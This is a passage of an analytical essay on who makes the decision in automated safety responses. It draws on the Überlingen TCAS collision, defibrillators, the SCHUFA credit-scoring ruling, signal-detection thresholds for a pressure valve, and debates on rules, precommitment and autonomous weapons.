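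There was little deliberation in either cockpit. The Boeing's captain was briefly alone at the controls while his copilot was in the lavatory. About two seconds after the advisory, he switched off the autopilot and began descending, which the investigators considered correct. In the Tupolev, the two pilots never discussed the conflict between the advisory to climb and the controller's instruction to descend. Six seconds after the advisory, the pilot flying pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction and mentioned traffic on the right, although the Boeing was on the left. Two seconds later the pilot pushed the column forward again. The copilot who objected had no official function on that flight, and nobody acted on what he said.

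The crew did have to choose whether to follow TCAS or the controller, and the rules were unclear. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and left the final decision on following TCAS to the captain. German regulations called the advisories "recommendations". Under guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, but this guidance had no legal force for either aircraft. According to an American circular, a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory effectively takes responsibility for the safety of the flight.

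Researchers had anticipated such conflicts. Inagaki recounts that a US Air Force project on cockpit automation in the 1970s found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose courses of action that were each reasonable but incompatible. Making either one choose better doesn't solve this problem, so someone has to establish beforehand which choice prevails.

In October 2002, the investigators recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS advisories whatever the controller says before, during or afterwards, unless doing so is too dangerous. They agreed in principle that the pilot should have the final power to decide, but noted that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". So a person can have the authority to decide without being better informed than the machine. Under the recommended rule, regulators would authorise TCAS's selections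 as a class, while pilots would still fly the manoeuvre and judge whether following the advisory is too dangerous.

### What pressing the button adds to a defibrillator

An automated external defibrillator treats cardiac arrest by giving an electric shock through pads on the chest. It analyses the heart's rhythm to determine whether a shock could help. With a semi-automatic model, a bystander then has to press a button to deliver the shock. A fully automatic model gives a warning and then delivers the shock itself.

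An automatic defibrillator delivers a shock if it detects a shockable rhythm. The semi-automatic model also requires a bystander to press a button. The button works only after the device has recommended a shock, so the bystander can prevent a shock but can't add one. Requiring the press improves safety only when the bystander withholds it for a good reason, such as someone touching the patient. It does harm when the bystander hesitates, panics or can't find the button.

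Most bystanders can't judge the heart's rhythm, so they have no independent basis for disputing the device's analysis of whether the patient needs a shock. But they can see whether anyone is touching the patient, which the device may not detect. Any useful deliberation before they press the shock button is therefore almost entirely about whether the surroundings are safe.

Two simulation studies bear on whether people use the press in this way. *A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation by untrained nursing students* (Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues, 2005) found that the students made fewer safety errors with the fully automatic device. *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers in the presence of a bystander* (Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues, 2008) found that the automatic device didn't compromise safety. Both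 studies used manikins, and the European Resuscitation Council noted in its 2010 guidelines that there were no human data to show whether the results would apply in practice.

This evidence is thin, but it counts against assuming that requiring a person to press a button makes a response safer. Each shock still depends on a person's action, but the requirement doesn't ensure that the person has checked anything. An untrained rescuer who presses because a recorded voice says "press the button now" is mostly just following the device's instruction.

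### When a credit score is the decision

In each of these cases, it was fairly clear which part of the system determined the response. It can be less clear in lending, where one company may compute a score and another may use it to grant or refuse a loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to determine where the decision was made in such a case, and it placed the decision earlier in the process than the companies had.

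A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people by predicting that they will behave like others with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but refused to reveal the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

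The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. The article applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU concluded that where a lender draws "strongly" on a score, computing the score is itself a decision.

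The court was also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions wouldn't require SCHUFA to explain its scoring, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. Treating the score as mere preparation would make the law easy to avoid. Under the ruling, such scoring is prohibited unless one of the regulation's exceptions applies.

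In engineering terms, computing a score is sense-making. Inagaki allows for a similar view when he applies the scale of automation levels to diagnosis. An expert system that offers several possible diagnoses is at level 2 or 3, while one that offers only the most likely diagnosis is at level 4. In either case a person may still choose the action, but they have less to decide when the system offers only one diagnosis.

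The ruling depends on how the lender uses the score. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whose scores fall below its minimum. Even if a loan officer signs every refusal, the score determines nearly all of them. If another bank refuses 55 of every 100 low scorers and 45 of every 100 high scorers, the score has little effect on the outcome, and the court's reasoning wouldn't clearly cover that bank. According to a commentary by Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, it was less clear that a score could be a decision than that the other conditions applied, and the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave.

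The judges were interpreting a law meant to protect individuals, so their definition doesn't automatically carry over to pressure vessels. But their reasoning about influence applies to engineering. If a faulty transmitter reads 2 bar too high, the valve opens at a true pressure of 8 bar, even though nobody has changed the controller or its limit. A change anywhere in the chain from sensor to valve can change which response occurs.

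### The objection that there is no separate decision stage

Some critics would go further and say that dividing a response into stages is a mistake. The philosopher John Dewey made an early version of this argument in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896). Psychologists of his time often explained behaviour as a sensation, then a central process, then a movement. Their usual example was a child who sees a candle, reaches for it, gets burned and pulls the hand back.

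Dewey objected that the sequence begins with an act of looking, in which the child moves the eyes and head, rather than with a bare sensation of light. Seeing then guides the arm throughout the reach, and the reach affects where the child looks. After the burn, the child sees the candle as something that hurts. Sensing and moving are therefore parts of one continuing coordination, rather than separate events with a decision in between.

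Rodney Brooks made an engineering case for a similar view in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). He built robots from layers that each connected sensors to motors, rejecting the usual design in which a robot perceives, builds a model of the world, plans and then acts. The lowest layer of one robot kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. A higher layer could suppress signals in a lower one. The robot got around a room without bumping into things, even though no central part received all the information and chose a course.

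Neuroscience offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural Correlates of Reaching Decisions in Dorsal Premotor Cortex*, showed monkeys two possible reach targets, and later a colour cue indicating the correct one. Cells in a brain area that prepares movements were active for both directions before the cue, but only the activity for the correct direction remained strong afterwards. This suggests that the brain starts planning several movements while still choosing among them, rather than planning only after it has chosen.

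Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) questioned that interpretation in *Single Reach Plans in Dorsal Premotor Cortex during a Two-Target Task*. They inferred the monkeys' intentions continuously and found signs of only one plan at a time. If a monkey favoured one target on some trials and the other on the rest, averaging the trials could make it look as though its brain had held both plans at once. But even if they are right, the same brain area seems to take part in choosing and preparing the movement, so their result doesn't support the idea of a separate decision-maker.

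These arguments do refute the idea that every system which responds to its surroundings must contain a distinct part that decides. But the four stages don't depend on that idea, because they can describe functions that a system performs, much as "digestion" describes what several organs do together. Dewey himself distinguished stimulus from response by function, meaning the part each plays in reaching an end. Brooks's robot selects between wandering and avoiding a wall without a distinct part that does the selecting. The connections between its layers settle which it does, and Brooks fixed them when he built it. In the monkeys, the experimenters could still ask when the reach was settled, whether or not the cells involved did anything else.

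It is useful to talk about separate stages when a designer can change one function without changing the others, even where one device performs two of them. For example, an engineer can raise the pressure vessel's limit without touching the transmitter, and a bank can raise its minimum score without SCHUFA changing how it computes scores.

In a system like Brooks's robot, it may be much harder to put a person at the decision stage. A person can approve a response only if it is proposed before it is carried out. A semi-automatic defibrillator allows for this between the analysis and the shock. The robot adjusts its motors continuously through several layers, so there is no single proposal for a person to approve. Its designer could add a button that cuts the power or require approval before a particular layer takes control, but would first have to create a point at which a person could approve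 or refuse.

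## How a threshold contains a choice

The pressure vessel's controller opens the valve at 10 bar, but nothing in the controller records why that limit was chosen. A lower limit would open the valve more often when the tank was safe, and a higher one would leave it shut more often when the tank was about to burst. Any limit therefore trades one kind of error against the other. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the Second World War, describes this trade-off precisely.

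### The best limit for given costs

Suppose that at each check the vessel is either safe or in a hazard, meaning that it will burst unless the valve opens. Let p be the probability of a hazard before the controller takes a reading, C_FT the cost of a false trip and C_MH the cost of a missed hazard. After the reading, the probability of a hazard has some new value, q. Opening the valve is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q) · C_FT. Leaving it shut is a mistake with probability q, at an expected cost of q · C_MH. Opening is cheaper when

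q / (1 − q) > C_FT / C_MH

The left side is the odds of a hazard. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after a reading x equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio L(x), which is how many times more probable that reading is in a hazard than in a safe tank:

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] · L(x)

Putting the two together gives the rule. The valve should open when

L(x) > β, where β = [(1 − p) / p] · [C_FT / C_MH]

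*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Each cost in the formula is the cost of an error minus the cost of the correct response in the same condition. If a burst costs 10,010 and opening the valve in time wastes gas worth 10, then C_MH is 10,000. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses the same subtraction in its version of the formula.

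To turn β into a pressure, we need to know how the readings vary. Suppose, with invented figures, that they average 9.25 bar in a safe tank and 10.75 bar in a hazard, and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar in both. It is simpler to count in standard deviations above the safe average, which puts the safe readings around 0 and the hazardous ones around 3. The likelihood ratio is then exp(3x − 4.5), and setting it equal to β gives

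limit = 1.5 + (ln β) / 3

Let p be 0.001, C_FT 10 and C_MH 10,000. Then β = 999 × 0.001, almost 1, and the limit is 1.5, which is 10 bar. The valve opens in 6.7 per cent of safe checks and stays shut in 6.7 per cent of hazards. The average cost per check is about 1.3, compared with 10 if the valve never opened. Because hazards are rare, there are still about 70 false trips for every correct one.

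The table shows what happens to the best limit when one input changes.

| Case | β | Best limit | False trips, as a share of safe checks | Misses, as a share of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1 | 1.50 (10.0 bar) | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| A miss costs half as much | 2 | 1.73 (10.1 bar) | 4.2% | 10.2% |
| A hazard is ten times as likely | 0.1 | 0.73 (9.6 bar) | 23% | 1.2% |
| Both errors cost the same | 999 | 3.80 (11.2 bar) | 0.007% | 79% |

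The transmitter, the tank and the physics are the same in the second row as in the first. Only someone's estimate of the harm has changed, and the plant now misses about 50% more hazards.

How much the costs matter depends on how well the sensor's readings separate the two conditions, which is measured by the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The vessel's distance of 3 is large. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, give typical values of 1 to 2 for common diagnostic tests and note that reports of 3 or more are rare. With a distance of 1, halving the cost of a miss would raise the best limit's miss rate from 31 to 58 per cent. If safe and hazardous readings never overlapped, any limit between them would avoid both errors, and nobody would have to compare their costs.

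### From a limit back to the costs

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false trip. If a system fires whenever the probability of a hazard reaches 5 per cent, the odds of a hazard at that point are 1 to 19, so the threshold minimises expected loss only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false trip. In general, a threshold of t minimises expected loss only if a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false trip.

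Medical researchers use this inference routinely. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. According to the National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many physicians say they would give anticlotting drugs at a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a clot in the lung if the patient couldn't have the definitive test. This implies that they consider leaving a clot untreated 9 to 19 times as harmful as treating someone who has none, though they may never have thought about that ratio.

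Choosing a limit implies how much worse a miss is than a false trip, even if nobody discusses costs. A plant manager might refuse to put a price on a burst and instead require that the valve miss no more than 1 per cent of hazards. For the vessel, that means a limit of 0.67, at which the valve opens in a quarter of all safe checks. This limit is best if a miss costs about 12,000 times as much as a false trip. On seeing that figure, the manager might accept it or decide that the requirement was too strict.

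A limit expressed as a probability gives the cost ratio directly, but a limit in bar doesn't, because β combines the costs with p. The vessel's limit of 10 bar fits a hazard probability of 0.001 and a cost ratio of about 1,000, but it also fits a probability of 0.01 and a ratio of about 100. Even a limit expressed as a probability gives the wrong ratio if the system's probabilities are inaccurate. If the limit is 5 per cent but only 1 per cent of the cases scored at 5 per cent turn out to be hazards, the real ratio is 99, not 19.

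Some cost ratio would justify almost any limit, even one that an engineer picked at random. So the mathematics can show that a limit has the same effect as a particular judgement, which someone can then accept or reject, but not that anyone made that judgement.

### Limits that nobody weighed

Many limits have no such judgement behind them, or at least none on record. Swets and colleagues describe three widely used blood tests for HIV. Each test measured an optical density, and its manufacturer chose the value that counted as positive. Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for these cutoffs, which differed considerably. One test caught 95 per cent of infections and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of uninfected samples. Another caught 92 per cent and wrongly flagged 5 per cent, and it's hard to think of a setting that would call for both trade-offs.

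The manufacturers originally set these limits for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. Clinics later used the same tests to diagnose people, for whom a false positive means further tests and possibly great distress. Someone may well have deliberated about the limits for screening blood, but clinics copied them for diagnosis. Swets and colleagues add that a drug company declined software that would have let physicians work out a suitable limit for their own setting.

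Buyers can also specify only half of the trade-off. Buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly demanded a high detection rate but set no maximum for false alarms, and manufacturers accepted this. A warning that sounded constantly would meet such a specification. Dangers are so rare in flight that officials had to ask whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly.

Software supplies default thresholds, and a probability threshold of 0.5 treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad, even though it looks neutral. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a study of a test for antibiotic-resistant bacteria, uses 0.5 as a reference point but states that it implies this equal weighting and isn't a recommended clinical limit. A hospital that copied the number without the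 warning would adopt the equal weighting too.

Choosing the limit that gives the most correct answers has the same effect. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy, the share of answers that are right, ranks systems as if both kinds of error were equally bad. They had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Most of those papers evaluated classifiers rather than setting limits for working systems, but an engineer who used accuracy to set the vessel's limit would choose the last row of the table. That limit raises accuracy from 93.3 to 99.9 per cent, but it misses 79 per cent of hazards and raises the average cost per check about sixfold.

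A threshold can therefore contain a choice that nobody ever deliberated over, as at the plant that never checked its controller's factory setting. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, makes a similar point about health care, where decision-makers face this trade-off "knowingly or unknowingly" and are sometimes unaware of the ratio their own threshold implies.

Having a person decide instead of an automatic limit doesn't guarantee that anyone weighs the consequences either. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Some technicians reported cracks in almost none of the sound specimens, while others reported them in almost all. Each technician was applying some threshold, but Swets and colleagues saw no sign that anyone controlled these thresholds. An automatic limit would at least have been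 the same at every base, and an engineer could have looked it up.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes two possible responses. Suppose the plant can also cut the heater, which costs 1 if the tank is safe and prevents the burst in four out of five hazards. Under the lowest-cost policy, the controller cuts the heater at 0.81 (about 9.7 bar) and opens the valve at 2.0 (10.25 bar). Adding this remedy raises the valve's best limit from 1.5 to 2.0, although the costs of opening the valve wrongly or too late are unchanged. The right limit for one remedy can therefore depend on which others the plant has.

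Similarly, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, extend the idea to a network defender who can take several actions in a fixed order, such as revoking users' certificates and finally blocking all outside access. They show that the best policy is again a set of thresholds. The threshold values depend on a reward that weighs keeping the service running against the loss from an intrusion, so each threshold still reflects a judgement about how much each of these matters.

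The formula also needs a value for p, which can change while the limit stays the same. If the vessel's hazards become ten times as likely during start-up, keeping the limit at 1.5 gives an average cost of about 7.3 per check, compared with 3.5 at the best limit for those conditions. For the HIV tests, p varied much more, from an estimated 30 infections per 100,000 low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. With constant costs, that would move the best β from about 3,000 to nearly 1, but the limits stayed the same. Often nobody knows p. If a plant's tanks have never burst, its engineers have to estimate the failure rate from other plants or from a model of how tanks fail.

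C_FT and C_MH are single numbers, so they don't show who bears each cost. Suppose a burst would cost the plant's owner 5,000 and the neighbours another 5,000. An owner who counts only the damage to the plant will halve C_MH and arrive at the second row of the table, with 10.2 per cent of hazards missed instead of 6.7. That threshold is correct for the owner's losses, but it misses too many hazards once the neighbours' losses are included. Designers and operators may also value the errors differently. Douer and Meyer observe that the threshold programmed into a machine may reflect its designers' values and not the operator's. Scurich and colleagues call the choice of an acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment", and the formula does not determine whose judgement to use.

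A controller that checked a safe tank every second, with a false-trip rate of 6.7 per cent and independent errors, would open the valve about four times a minute. The usual remedy is to combine readings. If the controller averages four independent readings, the scatter halves, and with the limit still at 1.5 both error rates fall from 6.7 per cent to about 0.13 per cent. But readings from one transmitter often share an error, for instance when its calibration has drifted. If the correlation between readings is 0.5, averaging four of them lowers the error rates only to 2.9 per cent, more than 20 times the rate for independent readings, and if the errors are identical, averaging doesn't help.

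Finally, the formula assumes that hazards don't respond to the limit. That is true of gas behind a valve that opens at 10 bar, but an intruder can learn what sets off an alarm. The US Transportation Security Administration allowed for this when it selected airline passengers for quicker screening. Officials told Scurich and colleagues, who had expected a fixed cut-off score, that the agency selects partly at random, with better scores raising the chance, so that an attacker can't rely on any particular kind of passenger getting through.

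### Stated preferences in place of a limit

In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, Booker and Musman (2020) deal with several of these complications by dropping the single limit. A person states what each outcome is worth, and a program works out the response.

Their simplest example is a network of four computers. Two are targets, and the attacker has to take over one of the other two before reaching a target. A sensor on each computer reports it as good or bad, sometimes wrongly. At each step the defender can reset either of the non-target computers, reset everything or do nothing. The defender gains 10 points for every step in which both targets are intact and loses 800 if the attacker takes one, which ends the game. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting one computer and 50 for resetting all of them.

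The program maintains a probability for each possible state of the network and updates it after every set of sensor reports. It then looks for the action with the highest expected total points over the coming steps. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices when one can't observe the state directly. The points imply a threshold, though nobody enters one. As a rough illustration that ignores later steps, resetting one computer, which loses 30 points, is worthwhile if it has more than a 3.75 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 800. If the loss were 400, the threshold would be 7.5 per cent.

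Booker and Musman write that they chose these utilities "somewhat arbitrarily", which is reasonable for a toy network, but it shows that people can write preferences down without thinking hard about them. Written preferences are still easier to challenge. An analyst who thinks 800 is too low can say so and change it, whereas an operator looking at a limit of 10 bar can't tell how bad a burst was assumed to be. Users can also enter their own prior beliefs about the state of the network, which makes p explicit as well.

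The resulting behaviour is much harder to inspect than a limit. In one version of the game, the sensors raise false alarms 10 per cent of the time and the attacker usually waits. The best policy then includes a long chain of contingencies in case repeated false alarms are hiding a real intrusion. Some solutions for this tiny network have more than 100,000 nodes. Booker and Musman argue that such decisions are probably beyond a person in a hurry, and they are likely right. But an operator couldn't read a policy of that size beforehand either, so people have to focus their deliberation on the points and the model of the network. That model is also simplified, for example by treating sensor errors as independent.

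In a more realistic example, an attacker steals a user's credentials and moves to a server that holds business files. Restoring the server removes the attacker, who can then return. If the program can also disable the user's account, it selects that action, because that stops the attack completely. Booker and Musman add the condition that disabling accounts must not be "too costly". Someone has to assign that cost a number before any attack begins, and an employee locked out during the working day might have set it higher.

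## Whether the decision moves to the designer

Before an automated response can work, someone has to choose a limit or the costs from which a program derives one. One could therefore reply to the claim that automation eliminates the decision by saying that a different person makes it earlier. The argument for this reply has three premises.

1. An automated response fires only under conditions that someone specified.
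2. Specifying those conditions settles what the system will do when they occur.
3. Settling what a system will do is deciding.

If all three premises are true, automation moves the decision from the operator to whoever specified the conditions, usually a designer. The pressure vessel fits this argument well, since an engineer chose the 10 bar limit. But each premise needs some qualification, and the qualifications affect who is answerable when the response goes wrong.

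### Conditions that several people specified

The first premise is hardest to apply when several people each specify a part. Suppose the plant's engineer sets the limit at 10 bar. The controller's manufacturer has programmed it to average the readings from the last five seconds, so that brief spikes don't cause false trips. If the pressure rises steadily by 0.2 bar per second, the average lags half a bar behind the true pressure, so the valve opens at 10.5 bar. Neither the engineer nor the manufacturer chose that figure. If the tank bursts at 10.3 bar, both can truthfully say that they never decided to let the pressure get that high.

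The premise is true if it means only that the conditions follow from things people specified. That reading also covers Booker and Musman's network defence, where a program worked out the policy from points that people entered. But the premise would then be true even if nobody had considered the conditions under which the response actually fires. The result may have come from several smaller decisions rather than a single one that could move to the designer. A plant can restore a single decision by testing the whole chain. The engineer chooses the opening pressure by raising the pressure at a realistic rate, seeing the valve open at 10.5 bar and accepting that figure.

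### What the designer settles

By choosing one of the possible limits, the designer sets the valve's position for every pressure on every occasion, whereas an operator at a button chooses between open and shut for one tank at one moment. Strictly speaking, then, the operator's decision hasn't moved to the designer, who made a different decision that left the operator with nothing to decide.

The second premise also requires that nobody can intervene between the condition being met and the response starting. If operators have thirty seconds to cancel, the designer has decided only what happens when they do nothing.

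Often someone other than the designer settles the response. A manufacturer that sells a controller with an adjustable limit leaves the choice to the buyer, and in Herring and Willett's plan for cyber defence the operator turns the automation on. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human input, but Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for what follows from it. For the vessel, those people would be whoever put the automatic trip into service and, arguably, everyone since who had the authority to switch it off and left it on.

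### Policies and second thoughts

The philosophy of intention gives good support to the third premise, that settling a response in advance is deciding. Michael Bratman treats a policy as a general intention that covers a recurring type of situation. His *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005) describes a person who enjoys wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards, and who can work after one glass but not after two. Knowing that the second glass will often be tempting, the person adopts a policy of having only one. Someone who adopts this policy on Monday has decided something about Thursday's second glass.

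Bratman thinks it is usually sensible to follow a policy without reconsidering it, because people have limited time and attention. But if they do reconsider and now prefer something else, they should normally act on that preference, and clinging to the old policy would be what he calls "policy worship". The wine case is an exception because the drinker knows that they would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it.

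An automatic trip leaves no room for reconsideration, and whether this is an advantage depends on why an operator would have overruled it. An operator who holds the valve shut at 10 bar because opening it would spoil the month's production figures is much like the drinker. An operator who holds it shut because a maintenance crew is standing at the outlet has noticed something the policy didn't allow for. Opening the valve anyway would be policy worship carried out by a machine. A designer who removes the override prevents both operators from intervening.

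Bratman's argument is about one person at two times. He leaves open whether it extends to the policies of a group or institution, and a safety system usually involves at least two people. Jon Elster met the same difficulty in his work on binding oneself in advance. His model in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) was Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. Ulysses knew the ropes would frustrate his own later wishes. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster acknowledged that he had pushed the comparison between Ulysses and constitutions too far, because people who write constitutions are often binding others.

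Safety engineers also make decisions that bind other people. The engineer who sets a pressure limit will rarely be in the control room when the pressure reaches it, and the operator may never have agreed to give up the choice. So the work on policies and precommitment supports the claim that a decision can be made in advance, but it doesn't show that one person's advance decision can replace another's. Replacing someone else's decision requires authority over that person as well as foresight.

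### Cases the designer never considered

Another objection to the relocation argument is that designers decide about types of situation rather than the particular situation in which harm happens. The people who set the vessel's limit, for example, were not thinking about a maintenance crew at the outlet.

Someone can make a decision without knowing the particulars. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, compares an autonomous weapon with a mortar. A soldier who fires a mortar at an enemy position doesn't know which enemy soldier will die, if any, but has still decided to fire. Someone who programs a weapon to attack enemy combatants similarly makes what Leveringhaus calls a macro-choice, while the machine makes the micro-choice of which combatant to attack.

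The comparison works as long as the particular case is of the type the designer had in mind. Every combatant the mortar might hit is someone the soldier meant to attack, but the valve's designer did not have the maintenance crew's case in mind. The designer decided that the valve would open at 10 bar, and on one day this meant it would open onto people, but it would be odd to say that the designer decided to expose them to gas. Somebody may have decided on each step that led to the accident even though nobody decided that the accident should happen.

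Leveringhaus also argues that even when the designer foresaw the case, nobody can revise the decision to kill once a commander releases a weapon that needs no operator. Soldiers under orders can still refuse to fire, and many have. Leveringhaus doesn't consider this loss a conclusive objection, because it might be worth accepting if the weapons saved enough lives, and because high-altitude bombing had already made such decisions harder to revise.

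In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why rules made in advance often fit particular cases badly. He treats a rule as a generalisation that people keep applying even where it doesn't serve its purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs because dogs often annoy customers. The ban covers too much, since it excludes a quiet guide dog, and too little, since it admits a customer who shouts into a telephone. DeCew's review of the book gives two of its other examples: not all driving above 55 miles per hour is hazardous, and some people over the drinking age of 21 can't drink responsibly. Schauer doesn't regard this poor fit as a defect, because if people dropped a rule whenever it failed to serve its purpose, they would be judging each case on its merits and the rule would make no difference.

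The vessel's limit is this kind of rule, because "10 bar" stands in for "about to burst". Even with a perfect transmitter, the two wouldn't be equivalent, because a tank with a corroded wall may burst at 9 bar and a new one may hold at 11. Schauer also describes rules as a way of allocating power, since a rule lets its author control what other people do later. This is close to the relocation argument, but it has the uncomfortable consequence that the author's power extends to cases the author would have decided differently.

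### When deciding in advance is cheaper

Judging every case separately has costs too. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two approaches in law. A speed limit is a rule, because legislators work out its content before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court works out afterwards what counts as excessive. Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to apply, because with a standard someone has to work out the answer each time. Which approach costs less overall therefore depends largely on how often the situation arises.

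We can adapt this comparison to safety responses, where a person would judge the case while it is happening. Let F be the one-off cost of working out a fixed response, and n the number of times the situation arises. Let j be the average cost of judging one case, including mistakes and any harm that occurs while people are thinking, and m the average loss per case because the fixed response doesn't fit. Fixing the response in advance is cheaper when

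F + n · m < n · j

If j is greater than m, that means n > F / (j − m). If m is greater than j, the fixed response never has the lower total, however often the situation arises.

Password guessing is a frequent and fairly uniform hazard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends £50,000 on a system that blocks the internet addresses responsible. An analyst would cost £15 per case, while wrongly blocking the occasional customer costs £1 per case on average. This fixed response becomes cheaper than the analyst after about 3,600 cases, which a company with 20,000 cases a year reaches in a little over nine weeks.

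Intrusions by skilled attackers into a hospital's network are rare, and each is different. The right response depends on where the attackers are and which machines patients are relying on. Suppose a hospital has two intrusions a year, and having experts judge each one costs £20,000. A simple fixed response, such as disconnecting everything, might cost an extra £150,000 each time in cancelled treatment, so it would never be worthwhile. The hospital could instead spend £2 million on detailed rules that distinguish many kinds of intrusion, which might reduce that extra cost to £5,000. Compared with using experts, the rules would pay for themselves after about 133 intrusions, or 67 years.

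The second option is possible because a law's level of detail doesn't depend on when someone supplies the detail. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes rules from standards only by this timing. A designer can therefore make a fixed response fit better by adding distinctions, but working out each one takes effort.

A fixed response can be worthwhile even for a rare hazard if j is large and the hazard is uniform enough for one response to fit. Dangerous pressure in a particular tank might occur only once in 50 years, but if the tank would burst before an operator could react, j includes the cost of a burst tank.

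A manufacturer that supplies 1,000 such plants would also expect the event about 20 times a year across all of them, and can spread F over all its customers. This is a good economic reason to move the decision from the plant's own engineer to the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer chooses a bad limit, all 1,000 plants will have it.

### Robillard on autonomous weapons

Michael Robillard defends something close to the relocation argument in the debate about autonomous weapons. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he argues that it is incoherent to treat such a weapon as making genuine decisions without being responsible for them, as some critics do. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it is responsible for its decisions and may also have rights or interests. Otherwise, it is a social institution in physical form, and we should treat any harm it does like harm from other collective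 actions. In a blog post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he adds that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office building full of workers carries out the procedure.

In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, Robillard (2025) rules out the first option because he doesn't believe any program will ever be conscious. He also worries that phrases such as "fully autonomous" could lead engineers to see a weapon's actions as separate from their own, which would give them less reason to examine their part in any harm.

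One reply is that Robillard's dilemma depends on what "decision" means. A weapon that attacks one tank and spares another selects between them, but a system can select without being responsible for anything. A guard dog selects whom to bite, and its owner answers for it. Robillard could accept this and say that the dog and the weapon both fall under his second option. But that establishes only that the weapon isn't answerable, not that the people behind it decided what it did. Leveringhaus goes some way towards the further claim in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), where he argues that such weapons are best seen as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made.

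Robillard also accepts that some harms are genuine accidents, which nobody could have foreseen and nobody is responsible for. His critics can answer that such harms are what they mean by a gap in responsibility. The disagreement is then about how many harms count as accidents, and Leveringhaus has a good argument that few do. People who deploy an autonomous weapon can't predict each thing it will do, but they know that it is likely to do something unexpected, so they are responsible for imposing that risk on anyone nearby. This preserves much of Robillard's conclusion, except that the people who deployed the weapon decided only to impose a risk, not to carry out the particular attack.

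A reader commenting on Robillard's post argues that if some people train a weapon to recognise targets and others program it to fire on them, each contribution may be so remote from the harm that nobody can tell whom to blame. Robillard replies, in effect, that assigning responsibility can be complicated and imprecise but still possible. He suggests borrowing from the law on defective drugs, where companies in the supply chain can be liable without being at fault. That would get victims compensated, but it works precisely because a court doesn't have to find out who decided what.

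### Whether the aim refutes itself

If people always decide at some point, the aim of removing the decision might seem self-contradictory, because removing a decision is itself a decision.

Deciding on a policy is different from making the decisions that fall under it. John Rawls drew a similar distinction in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) between justifying a practice and justifying an action within it. People can debate whether baseball should allow four strikes, but a batter who has had three can't ask for a fourth on the grounds that it would be best overall this time. In the same way, a plant manager can decide that the valve should open automatically at 10 bar so that nobody has to decide when the pressure gets there. There is no contradiction in making one decision to avoid later ones. If the valve opens forty times in ten years, the manager's one decision has replaced forty.

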